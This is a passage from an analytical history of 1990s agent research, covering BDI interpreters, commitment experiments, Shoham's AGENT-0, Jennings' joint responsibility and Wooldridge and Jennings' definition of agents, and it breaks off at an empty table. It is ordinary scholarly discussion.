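The program's plans contain its knowledge of how to achieve things. Each plan has an invocation condition (the event that triggers it), a precondition (what must be true for the program to use it) and a body (a list of actions and subgoals). When the program adopts a plan, it puts the plan on a stack. If a step is a subgoal, the program puts a plan for that subgoal on top, carries it out and then returns to the plan below, much as an ordinary program handles nested procedure calls. Each stack is an intention. The program can have several intentions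 at once, and can suspend one until some condition is true.

An interpreter runs through the same cycle again and again. Suppose that the program guiding an aircraft has just received a later landing time:

1. It reads the queue of new events and looks for plans that the new landing time triggers and whose preconditions are true. It finds one for slowing down and one for taking a longer route.
2. It deliberates and selects the plan for slowing down.
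3. It adds this plan to its intentions.
4. If any intention calls for a basic action now, it performs the action. Here, it requests a lower speed.
5. It adds any events that have occurred in the meantime, such as a new wind report, to the queue.
6. It removes the desires it has satisfied and the intentions it has completed.
7. It removes desires that have become impossible and intentions that it can no longer carry out, and starts again.

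A programmer can add a step at the end of the cycle to control which changes in its intentions the program detects when it next looks for options. This step can make the program more or less committed to its plans.

Rao and Georgeff used these ideas in OASIS, an air-traffic system with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. In 1995 it was on trial at Sydney airport, where it received live radar data alongside the existing system. One agent worked out the best landing order and committed to it single-mindedly. It kept to the sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. It did not recalculate the sequence each time the wind changed, which decision theory would have required.

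They also report that in a simulation of air combat, replacing rules written in FORTRAN with plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. This is good evidence that such plans are convenient for programmers. But the two ways of programming differ in many respects, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from organising the program around beliefs and intentions.

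### Bold and cautious agents

David Kinny and Georgeff tested the value of commitment more directly in 1991. They used a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Marc Ringuette had built for experiments on agents. Holes appear at random and vanish after a while. In the original game, the agent has to push tiles into the holes, but in Kinny and Georgeff's version it only has to reach them before they vanish. They measured the agent's effectiveness as the score it achieved divided by the score it could have achieved.

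A bold agent carried out its whole plan before considering another, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and how long the agent took to make a plan. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Caution became less effective as planning took longer.

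They also tried agents that stuck to their plans but reacted to particular events. A bold agent did better if it replanned when its target hole disappeared. This resembles single-minded commitment and supports Rao and Georgeff's claim that a program can limit how often it reconsiders, provided it can recognise important changes immediately. Recognising them took little effort in the Tileworld, but in an airport, working out whether a change in the wind matters may take much of the effort that commitment is meant to save.

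The experiments show that stored intentions can affect how well a program performs. When Kinny and Georgeff changed only how long an agent kept its plan, its score changed, but no fixed degree of commitment was best. Other researchers who repeated and extended the experiments also found that the value of filtering out options depends considerably on the environment. A designer cannot learn from any of the three commitment axioms how quickly the world will change.

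### Does the logic describe the programs?

In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff present the interpreter's cycle as a faithful version of their theory, but concede that no computer could run it in this ideal form, because that would require calculating every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. A theorem prover might also not reach an answer until after the aircraft had landed. The practical program uses the same cycle but stores much simpler data.

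The differences affect what the attitudes mean. In the logic, an agent is single-minded if it drops its intention when it no longer believes that success is an option. PRS stores only facts about the present, so it has no belief about whether success is still an option. A programmer might treat an intention as impossible when all the available plans have failed, but the agent might then give up when there is a way to succeed that isn't in its library. In OASIS, for example, the aircraft agents' plans include only the routes that use the least fuel, although there may be many other ways to arrive on time.

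Rao and Georgeff do suggest a connection for intentions. They describe the stack of plans as an efficient way to represent all the branches in the agent's intention worlds, because the interpreter generates each course of action only when it needs it. But they don't prove that what the stack represents always obeys the axioms. Without such a proof, one can't tell from the logic alone what a particular program will do, or show from the contents of its memory that it has the intentions the logic describes.

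Singh wanted a theory of intention that did not depend on stored plans. In *Intentions*, he requires that it also apply to agents that mostly react to their surroundings, since people find the concept of intention useful precisely when they don't know how a system works inside. Intentions in his theory are closer to attitudes that an observer ascribes to an agent, whereas those in PRS are data that the program reads and changes. Cohen and Levesque's logic can serve as a specification for either kind of agent.

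Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that by 1995 the logics and the programs had developed for almost ten years with little connection between them. Wooldridge and Jennings observed in their survey that nobody had yet formalised the link, and researchers spent much of the next decade trying to do so.

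## 1990–1995: Commitments to other agents

An assistant that keeps trying to book a flight to Sydney has an individual commitment, which is to its own goal and lasts until some condition releases it. When an airline confirms the booking, it makes a social commitment to give the passenger a seat, which it can't cancel just by changing its mind. In the early 1990s Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, built social commitments into a programming language, and Jennings based a theory of teamwork between programs on such commitments.

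### Programs with obligations

Shoham coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989, according to his later survey *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming*. The fullest account, Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), presents it as a special case of object-oriented programming. Objects can ordinarily hold any data and exchange any kind of message, but Shoham limits an agent's state to beliefs, capabilities and obligations, and requires each message to have a definite type, such as informing, requesting or promising. Other researchers had used the logic of knowledge to analyse existing computer networks, but Shoham wanted programmers to design systems in such terms from the start.

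He imagines a car factory where a welding robot called Calvin promises to weld ten cars in one day for Alfred, who handles regular orders. Brenda, who handles special orders, asks Calvin to weld four of hers, but Calvin refuses because Alfred still has six cars waiting. She asks Alfred to release Calvin from its promise, and he refuses too. She then turns to the program that coordinates the plant, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars before going back to Alfred's. The outcome depends on what Calvin has promised and who is entitled to release it, not on what Calvin wants.

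### Decisions as obligations to oneself

Shoham's logic attaches a time to every attitude. In slightly simplified notation, its main statements are:

- B(a, t, φ): at time t, agent a believes φ.
- OBL(a, b, t, φ): at time t, agent a is obligated to agent b to see that φ is true.
- CAN(a, t, φ): at time t, agent a is capable of making φ true.

The statement φ has a time of its own, so at nine o'clock Calvin can owe Alfred a car that is finished by ten. Shoham had at first treated decision as a further basic notion. He then found that he could define it as an obligation to oneself:

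DEC(a, t, φ) = OBL(a, a, t, φ).

Under this definition, decisions are easier to revoke than promises. An agent can't release itself from what it owes to others, but it can cancel anything owed to it. A decision is something the agent owes to itself, so the agent can cancel it at any time. The decision stands until then, which gives it some of the stability that Bratman wanted intentions to have, but the agent gets no guidance about when to reconsider.

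Shoham places four conditions on these attitudes, and he regards them as weak:

- **Consistency.** An agent's beliefs at any moment are consistent with one another, and so are its obligations, whoever it owes them to. Calvin cannot be obligated to weld Alfred's car and to leave it unwelded for Brenda's sake.
- **Good faith.** An agent commits itself only to what it believes it can do and will do. In symbols, OBL(a, b, t, φ) → B(a, t, ABLE(a, φ) ∧ φ), where ABLE means being capable at the time φ is due.
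- **Introspection.** An agent knows which obligations it has and which it doesn't have. It need not know what others owe to it.
- **Persistence.** An agent keeps a belief until it learns something that contradicts it. It keeps an obligation until the other party releases it, or until it realises that it can no longer do what it promised.

Shoham states persistence only as an informal guideline, because the logic of how beliefs last over time turned out to have many subtle problems.

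The good-faith condition makes obligation in this logic narrower than obligation in ordinary life. A swindler who sells a ticket he never means to honour still owes his customer a seat, but Shoham's logic gives him no such obligation because he doesn't believe he will provide one. This is harmless if every agent is a program written to be honest, but it means that OBL describes the state of mind of the agent that owes something as well as what it owes.

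### An agent without desires

None of these attitudes represents what an agent wants. Shoham thought desires, goals and intentions important but complex, and preferred to start from notions he considered more basic. He assumed only that an agent's beliefs, obligations and capabilities are consistent, not that it acts in its own best interests. He expected programmers to need stronger assumptions about rationality in the future, but neither the idea of an agent nor the usefulness of his method depended on them. His student Becky Thomas later designed a language that included intending and planning.

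Such an agent still meets Wooldridge and Jennings' requirement of at least one pro-attitude, because their list includes obligation and commitment. But an observer would have to adapt Dennett's strategy. To predict what Calvin will do next, she needs to know what it has promised and to whom, but not what it wants.

Shoham distinguished his decisions from Cohen and Levesque's goals, which are also called choices. Their operator represents the desires that an agent has chosen to pursue, but under their realism requirement everything the agent believes is also a goal. In Shoham's logic, decisions imply beliefs instead. By the good-faith condition, an agent that has decided to do something believes that it will happen, but it can believe that the sun will rise without having decided anything about it. An agent cannot choose what it believes to be impossible in either system. Shoham described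 the difference as one between deciding to act and deciding to pursue a goal, and he thought both notions worth having.

### How AGENT-0 books a flight

AGENT-0 is a deliberately simple language that Shoham designed to gain experience with real programs. A program in it lists the agent's capabilities, its initial beliefs, and rules for taking on commitments. At regular intervals, which the programmer sets, an interpreter goes through two steps:

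1. It reads the new messages and updates the agent's beliefs, then its commitments.
2. It carries out the commitments whose time has come.

The agent can commit itself only to actions that it can perform directly, so it never has to plan.

Shoham's example is an airline's booking agent, adapted from one of McCarthy's. To confirm a reservation, the agent commits itself to issuing a boarding pass one hour before the flight, provided that the passenger is there. Its initial beliefs include the timetable and the number of seats left on each flight. The main commitment rule amounts to this:

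| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Message | A customer requests a boarding pass for a passenger on a certain flight |
| Beliefs | The flight has at least one seat left |
| Existing commitments | The agent has not promised anyone a pass for this passenger at the same departure time |
| New commitment to itself | Reduce the number of seats left by one |
| New commitment to the customer | Issue the boarding pass |

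So one request produces both a decision and a social commitment. Before storing them, the interpreter also checks that the agent can perform both actions and has not promised to refrain from either.

A passenger called Smith then books a flight from San Francisco to New York:

| Time | Smith's message | What the airline's agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 1:00 | Asks which flights leave on 18 April | Lists them an hour later, including flight 354 at 8:30 and flight 293 at 10:00 |
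| 3:00 | Requests a pass for flight 354 | Takes on no commitment, because the flight is full |
| 4:00 | Asks whether it is committed to issuing that pass | Replies at 5:00 that it is not |
| 6:00 | Requests a pass for flight 293 | Applies the rule and stores both commitments |
| 7:00 | Asks whether it is committed to issuing that pass | Replies at 8:00 that it is |
| 18 April, 9:00 | Informs it that he is at the airport | Believes him and issues the pass |

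Smith has to ask about each request because this simple program has no rule for notifying him. The last step works because AGENT-0 agents are, in Shoham's words, "completely gullible". They believe anything anyone tells them and drop any earlier belief that contradicts it. The program's check for double bookings is also cruder than the clerk's in the story on which Shoham based the program. The clerk refuses to book the same passenger on flights at ten and at noon, but the program compares exact departure times and would accept both.

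In AGENT-0, a commitment is a database pair of the agent to whom it is owed and the action. The interpreter deletes it when the other agent cancels the request, or when a change in beliefs means the committed agent is no longer capable of the action. Shoham recommends that an agent that drops a commitment because it is no longer capable should tell whoever was relying on it, but AGENT-0 does not enforce this.

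### "In the mind of the programmer"

The airline agent's beliefs and commitments are attitudes stored in databases. Shoham's definition of an agent nevertheless sounds like Dennett's view. Shoham defines an agent as anything whose state somebody views as made up of mental components, so agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". He agrees with Dennett and McCarthy that one can describe anything this way, even a light switch, though doing so isn't always worthwhile.

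But he didn't think that programmers could use the words as they pleased. If labels were arbitrary, one could swap "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components F112 and F358. To justify calling part of a machine a belief, he requires:

- a precise theory of belief, with a clear semantics, that corresponds to the everyday sense of the word
- a demonstration that the part in question obeys the theory
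- a demonstration that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing the machine.

Shoham's model case is the logic of knowledge for computer networks. Engineers already reasoned informally that processor B would hold back its next message because it knew that processor A didn't yet know the network was working again. Researchers used the logic S5 as their theory of knowledge. They defined what a processor knows much as Rosenschein defined what a register knows, and could easily show that knowledge in this sense obeys S5. The theory was useful because it let them prove properties of networks that would have been very cumbersome to state without the word "know".

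S5 matched everyday knowledge only approximately, since it makes every processor logically omniscient. Shoham thought this harmless when the facts are so simple that working out their consequences takes negligible time. The same logic would be useless for cryptography, because codes are secure only if an eavesdropper can't work out everything that follows from what she has seen.

The three requirements are hard to reconcile with the remark about the programmer's mind. If choosing to describe a machine in mental terms is enough to make it an agent, a demonstration has nothing left to establish. One can separate the two claims by saying that the programmer's choice makes something an agent, and the requirements determine whether the choice was justified. Someone who labelled a table of random numbers BELIEFS would then have an agent, but no good reason to call it one. Shoham's own definition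 is stricter, since it also requires the mental components to have precise definitions and roughly match their everyday counterparts. His considered view seems to be that the programmer's choice is necessary but not sufficient, in which case the phrase about the programmer's mind overstates it.

A more serious difficulty is that the programmer also chooses the theory. Shoham says there is no single right list of properties for belief or commitment, and expects different applications to need different ones. A programmer whose component fails the demonstration could therefore weaken the theory until it passes. The only limit is that the theory has to match the everyday meaning of the word, and Shoham lets whoever uses the theory judge how closely.

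AGENT-0 meets the second requirement only in part. Its beliefs are consistent because the language allows only simple facts and their negations, and the interpreter removes an old belief when a new one contradicts it. Yet the database could contain both "flight 293 leaves at 10:00" and "flight 293 leaves at 11:00", because an AGENT-0 belief can't express the rule that a flight has only one departure time. The interpreter checks that the agent is capable of an action before committing the agent to it. Good faith also requires the agent to believe that it *will* act, but the interpreter never stores such a belief. One could still ascribe the belief to the agent because the commitment is in its database.

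Shoham also hoped to turn existing devices, such as cameras, into agents that could take part in such exchanges, but he admitted that he had made little progress. "Who is to say where in the camera lie the beliefs?" he asked, wondering whether they would be in the state of one component or in a complicated sequence of changes. He thought it would help if the designer supplied part of the answer, for instance by stating what the camera believes when its light meter shows a certain reading. Until someone does so, one can't begin to show that the camera's beliefs obey a theory. Shoham listed grounding belief and commitment in the states of real machines among the remaining tasks.

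### Pledges and the rules for reviewing them

Jennings approached commitment through the problem of getting separate programs to work together. In his 1993 review *Commitments and conventions*, he argues that one generally can't tell from behaviour alone whether agents have coordinated their actions. In an example he takes from Searle, people sitting in a park all run to the same tree when it starts to rain, each wanting only to stay dry. A group of dancers might make the same movements because their choreography requires them to meet there. Only the dancers are coordinating, so Jennings concludes that coordination should be studied through each agent's mental state.

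Dennett could reply that an observer can watch the dancers on more than one afternoon. They would also run to the tree in sunshine, and would probably wait for a dancer who tripped. The example shows that a single episode is poor evidence, but it doesn't show that outside observers can't detect coordination. The point matters less to an engineer, because she has to decide what to put into the agents anyway.

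Jennings treats a commitment as a pledge, usually about a future action. It may be conditional, like a promise to play cricket tomorrow if the weather is fine. A commitment reserves the time and other resources that the action will need, so an agent's commitments must not conflict. Jennings sees no fundamental difference between a pledge to oneself to lose 12 pounds and a pledge to mend a friend's car. Shoham distinguished the two by who could cancel them, but Jennings puts everything about cancelling into a separate rule called a convention.

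A convention lists when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it should do then. For example, if the cricketer hears that a new garage will give a Ferrari to its first customer tomorrow, he may well reconsider his commitment to the match. Each commitment has exactly one convention, but an agent can use different conventions for different commitments.

Jennings takes the conditions for giving up a goal out of Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal and rewrites them as a convention. "Commitment" then means the same for every agent, and a designer who wants a different kind of agent changes only the convention. She could even describe an agent that pursues a goal it knows to be hopeless, which Cohen and Levesque's logic rules out. But commitment still depends partly on the convention, because an agent allowed to drop anything at any moment would hardly be committed at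 all.

Conventions also specify whom an agent should tell, which Shoham had left to the programmer. Jennings gives an example for agents that share a slow network. An agent that achieves its goal informs everyone with a related commitment. If it abandons the goal, it informs those who cannot succeed without it. It also informs those it would merely have helped, but only if the network isn't overloaded.

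### What a team owes its members

When several agents pursue a goal together, none of them has a full view of the situation. If a team is searching for a lost object, the agent that finds it is at first the only one that knows the search is over, and the others will keep looking until it tells them. Jennings therefore requires every team member to follow a minimum convention. A member whose commitment to the goal or to the team changes must inform the others, and a member that learns of such a change must consider whether the joint effort is still viable.

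Cohen and Levesque had included a similar duty in their 1991 theory of teamwork. In their version, an agent that privately concludes that the goal is finished must aim to make this *mutually* believed, meaning that everyone believes it, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Jennings points out that Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses had proved in 1984 that agents cannot reach such a state if messages may get lost. A rule that only requires a program to send a message is less demanding, and a programmer can implement it.

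Jennings' model, joint responsibility, extends the commitment to the plan as well as the goal. Members may give up the shared goal for the reasons that Cohen and Levesque allow. They may give up the agreed plan if it won't produce the result, or if someone can't carry out a step or has carried one out wrongly. Jennings keeps these reasons separate because a failed plan usually calls for a new plan rather than giving up the goal. The members first try to replan with the same team, then with a different team, and abandon the goal only if neither works.

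Researchers disagreed about whether a joint commitment is more than a set of individual ones. Jennings held that it is, and gave the example of a musician who plays his part in a symphony correctly but also means to make the visiting conductor look ridiculous. The musician intends to do his share without sharing the orchestra's goal. But elsewhere in the same article, Jennings says that only the minimum convention distinguishes a team from individuals whose commitments are closely related. If so, a joint commitment looks like a set of individual commitments plus a duty to report, and one could exclude the musician by requiring each player to be committed to the performance as a whole.

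### GRATE* and the electricity network

Jennings tested joint responsibility in GRATE*, a program he developed for his doctoral thesis, *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (1992). The program's predecessor, GRATE, had helped manage electricity transport and diagnose faults in the controller of a particle accelerator, as he recounts in *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions*. *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999), which first appeared in 1992, describes the experiments with GRATE*.

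Three agents look for faults in a network that carries electricity from power stations to customers. One monitors messages from the network and alerts the others if they indicate a fault. Another makes a quick, approximate diagnosis and then a more accurate one. The third works out which area has lost power, so that the diagnosing agent can check that the elements it suspects lie inside it. Meanwhile, the monitoring agent may discover that the fault was only momentary, in which case its partners are diagnosing a fault that doesn't exist. Further faults may also change the network so much that their work is based on false assumptions.

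The agent that sees the need for joint action becomes the organiser. It finds out who is willing to take part, chooses a plan, and proposes a time for each action. An agent that receives a proposal checks it against its existing commitments and accepts if there is no clash. Otherwise, it gives the time to the higher-priority action and reschedules the other, telling the organiser if the proposed time has to change.

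Each agent then stores the joint intention as a record with named fields. A record for diagnosing a fault gives the motive, the plan and the participants. The joint action starts at time 8 and must end by time 82. At time 19, the agents are to begin finding the blackout area, making a first diagnosis and monitoring the network. The final diagnosis follows at time 35. The agent responsible for the blackout area also has an individual intention, which lasts from time 19 to time 34 and names the joint action as its motive. A special module monitors whether each of these stored attitudes is still worth keeping.

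Jennings and Mamdani compared three ways of organising the agents:

| Group | Does it form a team with a shared plan? | What an agent does on finding that the joint action cannot succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Yes | Stops, and informs the others |
| Selfish | Yes, by the same procedure | Stops, and informs nobody |
| Implicit | No; cooperation emerges from exchanges of information | May pass on a result that leads others to stop |

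They varied the chance that the joint action would become unsustainable, and drew the reason and the moment at random. They then measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between when the reason arose and when an agent stopped working on the task. Suppose the monitoring agent recognises a momentary fault at once, but its two partners carry on for 18 and 24 cycles. The average waste is (0 + 18 + 24) / 3 = 14 cycles. If a message stops both partners after 2 cycles, the average falls to about 1.3.

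Jennings and Mamdani averaged the results over the three agents and 100 runs. The responsible group wasted significantly less effort than the other two. The implicit group came second because its agents sent results to agents they knew were interested, who could sometimes tell from them that a task had become pointless. The selfish group did worst. Its agents did not exchange information informally, because working out who might be interested takes effort. An agent that couldn't detect the problem itself therefore kept working.

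The comparison with the selfish group is more informative, because both groups formed teams and made plans by the same procedure. It is good evidence that telling one's partners when one stops saves work if plans often fail. But the measurement starts only when something has gone wrong and leaves out the effort of sending messages, so it favours agents that report. The result also doesn't depend on calling the records intentions. A programmer who had never heard of joint intentions could have given the selfish agents the rule "if you stop, tell the others" and presumably achieved much the same saving. The experiment therefore supports Jennings' conventions more directly than his use of mental terms.

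### Does all coordination reduce to commitments?

Jennings made a much more general claim, that every method of coordination comes down to commitments and conventions. His main argument concerns goals that can be achieved only if each of several agents does its part. One agent's part is worthless if another fails, so it makes sense for an agent to start only if it believes the others will do theirs. That belief is certainly necessary, and a pledge is one good reason to hold it, but Jennings doesn't show that it is the only one. An agent might also expect the others to act because, for example, their programs leave them no alternative.

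He also described three established methods that don't mention commitments. In an organisation with fixed roles, an agent that takes on the role of diagnosing high-voltage faults in effect commits itself to that kind of work, and a periodic review of the organisation is the convention. Agents that exchange outlines of their plans commit themselves for a shorter time, and by an unspoken convention report only significant changes. A detailed joint plan commits each agent to particular actions at particular times, and the convention determines when to replan.

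These translations are plausible, and they usefully show that the methods differ mainly in how long and how precisely they bind an agent. They come easily partly because the terms are so broad. A commitment can be explicit or implied, and a convention can be empty. Jennings also excludes from the start any system, such as a neural network, whose simple components cooperate only through interactions the designer fixed in advance. With such systems excluded, it is hard to think of a case that would refute the claim, which works better as a way of comparing methods than as a discovery about them.

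One question Jennings left open was how to make agents honour their commitments. In both AGENT-0 and GRATE*, a commitment is an entry in the memory of the agent that made it. If the airline's database lost the entry for Smith, the agent would tell him, if he asked, that its records showed no commitment to him. Smith would reasonably insist that the airline still owed him a boarding pass. He needs a record that doesn't belong to the airline alone, and some researchers later proposed treating commitments as public facts created by the messages between agents.

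## 1994–1998: The argument for the definition and its reception

By 1994 researchers were applying the word "agent" to airline programs that stored commitments, to circuits that stored no sentences, and to robots whose designer thought symbolic beliefs unnecessary. Wooldridge and Jennings argued for their definition in a survey for a 1994 workshop and again in a longer journal article in 1995. In both, they defined an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. The workshop version also explains why they rejected two other definitions.

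### Why not define agents by what they do?

The workshop version begins with a dictionary definition of an agent as someone or something that "exerts power or produces an effect". This suggests defining agents by their actions. Researchers often add that an agent acts autonomously, without direct intervention or guidance, and rationally, in the sense that it maximises its performance by some measure. Wooldridge and Jennings object that a transistor would then qualify as an agent. It is about the simplest electronic switch, but it works without intervention, and one can easily choose a measure by which it performs perfectly.

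They also found the notion of action too unclear to build on. In an example they took from Searle, what Gavrilo Princip did in Sarajevo in 1914 could be described as pulling a trigger, firing a gun, killing Archduke Franz Ferdinand or starting the First World War, and all four descriptions seem valid. Looking for causes doesn't help either. Someone who waves to a friend lifts an arm because muscles contract, the muscles contract because neurons fire, and so on. One can stop the regress by declaring some actions primitive, but they considered this philosophically suspect.

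Their other candidate came from Shoham, who had observed that people in artificial intelligence often use "agent" for "high-level" systems, which represent the world in symbols and perhaps reason logically. This excludes transistors, thermostats and the artificial neurons of a neural network, but also the robots of Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks built his robots from layers of simple behaviours that compete for control, with basic ones such as avoiding obstacles taking precedence. The robots had no symbolic model of the world and did no explicit reasoning, yet they performed tasks that would have been impressive for a symbolic program. Wooldridge and Jennings did not want a definition that excluded such systems, so they turned to what was "perhaps the most widely held view", that an agent is something that appears to have beliefs and desires.

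The example of Princip is weak evidence against defining agents by action. People may disagree about how to describe what he did, but nobody doubts that he did something. If anything, the example shows why attitudes are useful. Princip presumably intended to kill the Archduke but not to start a world war, and one can't express this difference without mentioning what he intended.

The transistor is a better objection, but it applies equally to the definition Wooldridge and Jennings adopted, because one can also describe a transistor as wanting to pass current whenever it believes that it should. They protect their definition by requiring the description to be the simplest one. Someone who defines agents by action could add the same requirement, since the simplest description of a transistor doesn't mention autonomy or rationality. The 1994 argument therefore gives little reason to prefer attitudes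 to actions, but it does show that either kind of definition needs a test of simplicity.

In the journal version, Wooldridge and Jennings left out the whole discussion and made the appearance of beliefs and desires their "starting point", which they placed after the weak and strong notions of agency. Autonomy, which had been too weak a criterion in 1994, became one of four properties that together are harder to satisfy than autonomy alone.

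Both versions compare agents with concurrent objects, which are self-contained pieces of software that run side by side and exchange messages. The journal version also omits the 1994 sentence in which the "only significant difference" is that agents are defined by beliefs, goals and so on. Under the weak notion, software can be an agent without having beliefs.

### From explaining people to defining agents

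The rest of the argument is nearly identical in the two versions, and in *Agents as Intentional Systems*, an online draft of this part dated 4 November 1994. It has seven steps:

1. People successfully explain and predict one another's behaviour by beliefs and wants.
2. As McCarthy had argued, it can be legitimate and useful to do the same for machines.
3. But one can describe more or less anything in this way, even very simple automata.
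4. The more we know about a system, the less we need such descriptions.
5. When a system is very complex, however, an explanation of its mechanism may be impracticable even for someone who has a complete picture of how it works.
6. In that case a description by beliefs and desires may be more appropriate, if it is consistent and simpler than the alternatives.
7. Being an intentional system seems to be necessary for being an agent, and a search for some further condition found no unified account of one.

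Step 3 threatens the definition, because a definition that covers everything is useless. Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate the problem with Shoham's example of a light switch treated as a very cooperative agent. In this description, the switch can transmit current whenever it likes, and does so exactly when it believes that we want it to. We flick the switch to tell it what we want. The description is consistent and fits everything the switch does, but most adults would find it absurd.

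Shoham says that describing a light switch as a cooperative agent "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description. He contrasts the switch with things whose workings we know less well. This treats knowing the mechanism and having a simple description as one reason, but the story is pointless because the switch's behaviour is simple, whatever we know about the wiring. To predict the light from the story, we must already know that pressing the switch down means we want current. If we know this, we can just say that the light is on when the switch is down. The switch's supposed beliefs and cooperative character add nothing to this rule, which even a child who has never heard of electricity can use.

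Wooldridge and Jennings's example for step 5 has a similar weakness. Even if we had a complete technical description of a computer, they say, we would hardly use it to explain why a menu appears when we click on an icon. This is true, but it doesn't follow that we should say the computer believes we want the menu. "Clicking on the icon opens the menu" is shorter than either explanation. A fair comparison must therefore include descriptions that mention neither circuits nor beliefs.

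Wooldridge and Jennings's argument works better for the digital assistant that arranges its owner's trip to a conference. The assistant might try the train when the flights are full, and stop searching if the owner decides not to go. Saying that it wants to get its owner to the conference and knows what is available is much shorter than listing the rules that would cover all of this.

### Does a system stop being an agent once we understand it?

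Step 4 seems to make agency depend on ignorance. Users of a meeting scheduler might say that it wants to keep Fridays free. Its programmer knows that it picks the slot with the highest score, and that somebody once entered a low score for Fridays. The users find it most convenient to describe the scheduler in terms of what it wants, but the programmer doesn't. If convenience decides whether something is an agent, the scheduler is an agent for the users but not for the programmer, and it would stop being one for them as soon as she explained how it works.

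Step 5 provides a partial answer, because someone can know every rule in a system and still be unable to work out what it will do. Brooks's robots are an example. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, object that, with his method, a robot's overall behaviour emerges only when its parts interact with one another and the environment. Engineers must find out what the robot will do by trial and error, and with many layers the interactions become too complex to understand. Even the person who wrote all the rules might predict such a robot best by supposing that it is trying to reach the door. Understanding a system's parts doesn't make the mental description redundant unless it also yields a short account of the whole.

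The rest of the answer depends on whether one stresses convenience or simplicity, since the definition mentions both. The most convenient description changes when somebody reads the code. But one could take "simplest" to mean the simplest description that exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it, as Dennett did when he defined real patterns. The programmer's explanation would then show that the scheduler had never been an agent and that its users had been mistaken.

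This second reading makes agency independent of the observer, but it also means that nobody could ever be sure something was an agent, because someone might later find a simpler description. It also fits badly with the view that beliefs and desires are "abstraction tools", since a tool is useful to some people and not to others. Wooldridge and Jennings do not choose between the two readings in the survey. Most of their discussion of explanation supports the first, in which whether something is an agent depends partly on the people describing it.

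### Do the weak notion and the definition agree?

The weak notion requires autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness, while the definition requires that the simplest description of a system be one in terms of mental attitudes. Neither implies the other. The table applies both to familiar programs and to MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections. The verdicts in the last column are open to argument because nobody has measured how simple the descriptions are.

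| System | Does it have all four properties? | Is the simplest description one by attitudes? |
|---|---|---|
| xbiff, which signals new mail | No, it takes no initiative | No, "new mail changes the icon" is enough |
| A chess program | No, it makes moves but has no language for dealing with other agents | Yes, if Dennett is right about predicting its moves |
| MYCIN | No, a user supplies its information and other people act on its advice | Plausibly, since its advice depends on what it has concluded about the patient |
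| The conference assistant | Yes, if it can also deal with other people's assistants | Yes |

A solitary animal would be another example. It may have no language for communicating with others, but most people would find it hard to describe its hunting without saying what it wants.

Some agents in the weak sense may also fail to satisfy the definition. Wooldridge and Jennings call Telescript perhaps the first commercial agent language, but they remark that it does not embody the strong notion of agency. The company General Magic developed it for programs that move between computers and trade in electronic marketplaces. Wooldridge and Jennings also include Concurrent METATEM, Michael Fisher's language for running specifications written in a logic of time, although its agents "are not defined in terms of mentalistic constructs". Beliefs might still give the simplest description of a program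 written in one of these languages, but Wooldridge and Jennings call the programs agents without making that comparison.

The strong notion also differs from the definition. It requires a system to have the four properties, which the definition does not mention, and to be "conceptualised or implemented" in human terms, but it has no test of simplicity.

The word "conceptualised" leaves open whose view of the program counts. Suppose two companies independently write identical schedulers. The engineers at one company think of theirs as having beliefs and intentions, while those at the other think of theirs as a database with some rules. If the designers' view counts, only the first scheduler is an agent in the strong sense, although the two will always behave alike. If anyone's view counts, both are agents as soon as one user thinks of the program as having beliefs and intentions.

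"Implemented" has the opposite problem. In Shoham's language AGENT-0, a programmer could write a controller for a light switch that stores a belief about what the user wants and then a commitment to transmit current. Both would be real data structures that the program reads and changes, yet the simplest description would still be that the light is on when the switch is down. A stored attitude is therefore not sufficient for the definition. It is not necessary either, because Wooldridge and Jennings wanted to leave room for robots like Brooks's.

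### Is there more to being an agent?

In step 7 Wooldridge and Jennings ask whether being an intentional system is sufficient as well as necessary for agency. They answer by citing Shardlow's 1990 Master's thesis, which searched the cognitive science literature for a concept that unifies the various ideas of an agent. Shardlow concluded that an agent might have something more than a capacity for beliefs and desires, but that whatever it was, "it admits no unified account within cognitive science". Their definition follows immediately, beginning with the word "So".

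That word is too strong. Shardlow left open whether there is a further condition. His failure to find one is some evidence that none exists, but he was looking for a *unified* account. Different kinds of agent might have to meet different conditions, and then his search would have failed in the same way. The light switch also shows that having a consistent description in terms of beliefs and desires isn't sufficient. The question only makes sense for systems that have already passed the test of simplicity.

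Action is an obvious candidate for the missing condition. The workshop version quotes Shardlow as saying that agents act and "that is why they are called agents". MYCIN may have something like beliefs about a patient and the aim of identifying an infection, but it does nothing except answer the person at the keyboard. Wooldridge and Jennings bring action back indirectly by requiring at least one pro-attitude, since pro-attitudes guide what an agent does. Applying this requirement to MYCIN means deciding whether giving advice counts as acting, which is the kind of question they had hoped to avoid when they gave up defining agents by action.

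### Theories as specifications

The journal version also discusses what a theory of agents is for, which the workshop version does not. Wooldridge and Jennings regard such a theory as a specification, and a logic of belief and intention as a language for writing specifications. One advantage of this view is that software engineers already know to ask how much a specification language can express, how concise its specifications are, and how to turn one into a working program.

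They acknowledge that other researchers had different purposes. Some wanted the agent itself to store formulas about beliefs and intentions and draw conclusions from them. Others, like Hintikka in his early work, wanted to analyse a concept that interests philosophers or cognitive scientists. The purpose determines what counts as a fault in the theory. Logical omniscience, the result that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, is a problem for all three, but for different reasons:

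| Purpose of the theory | What it would be used for | Why omniscience is a problem |
|---|---|---|
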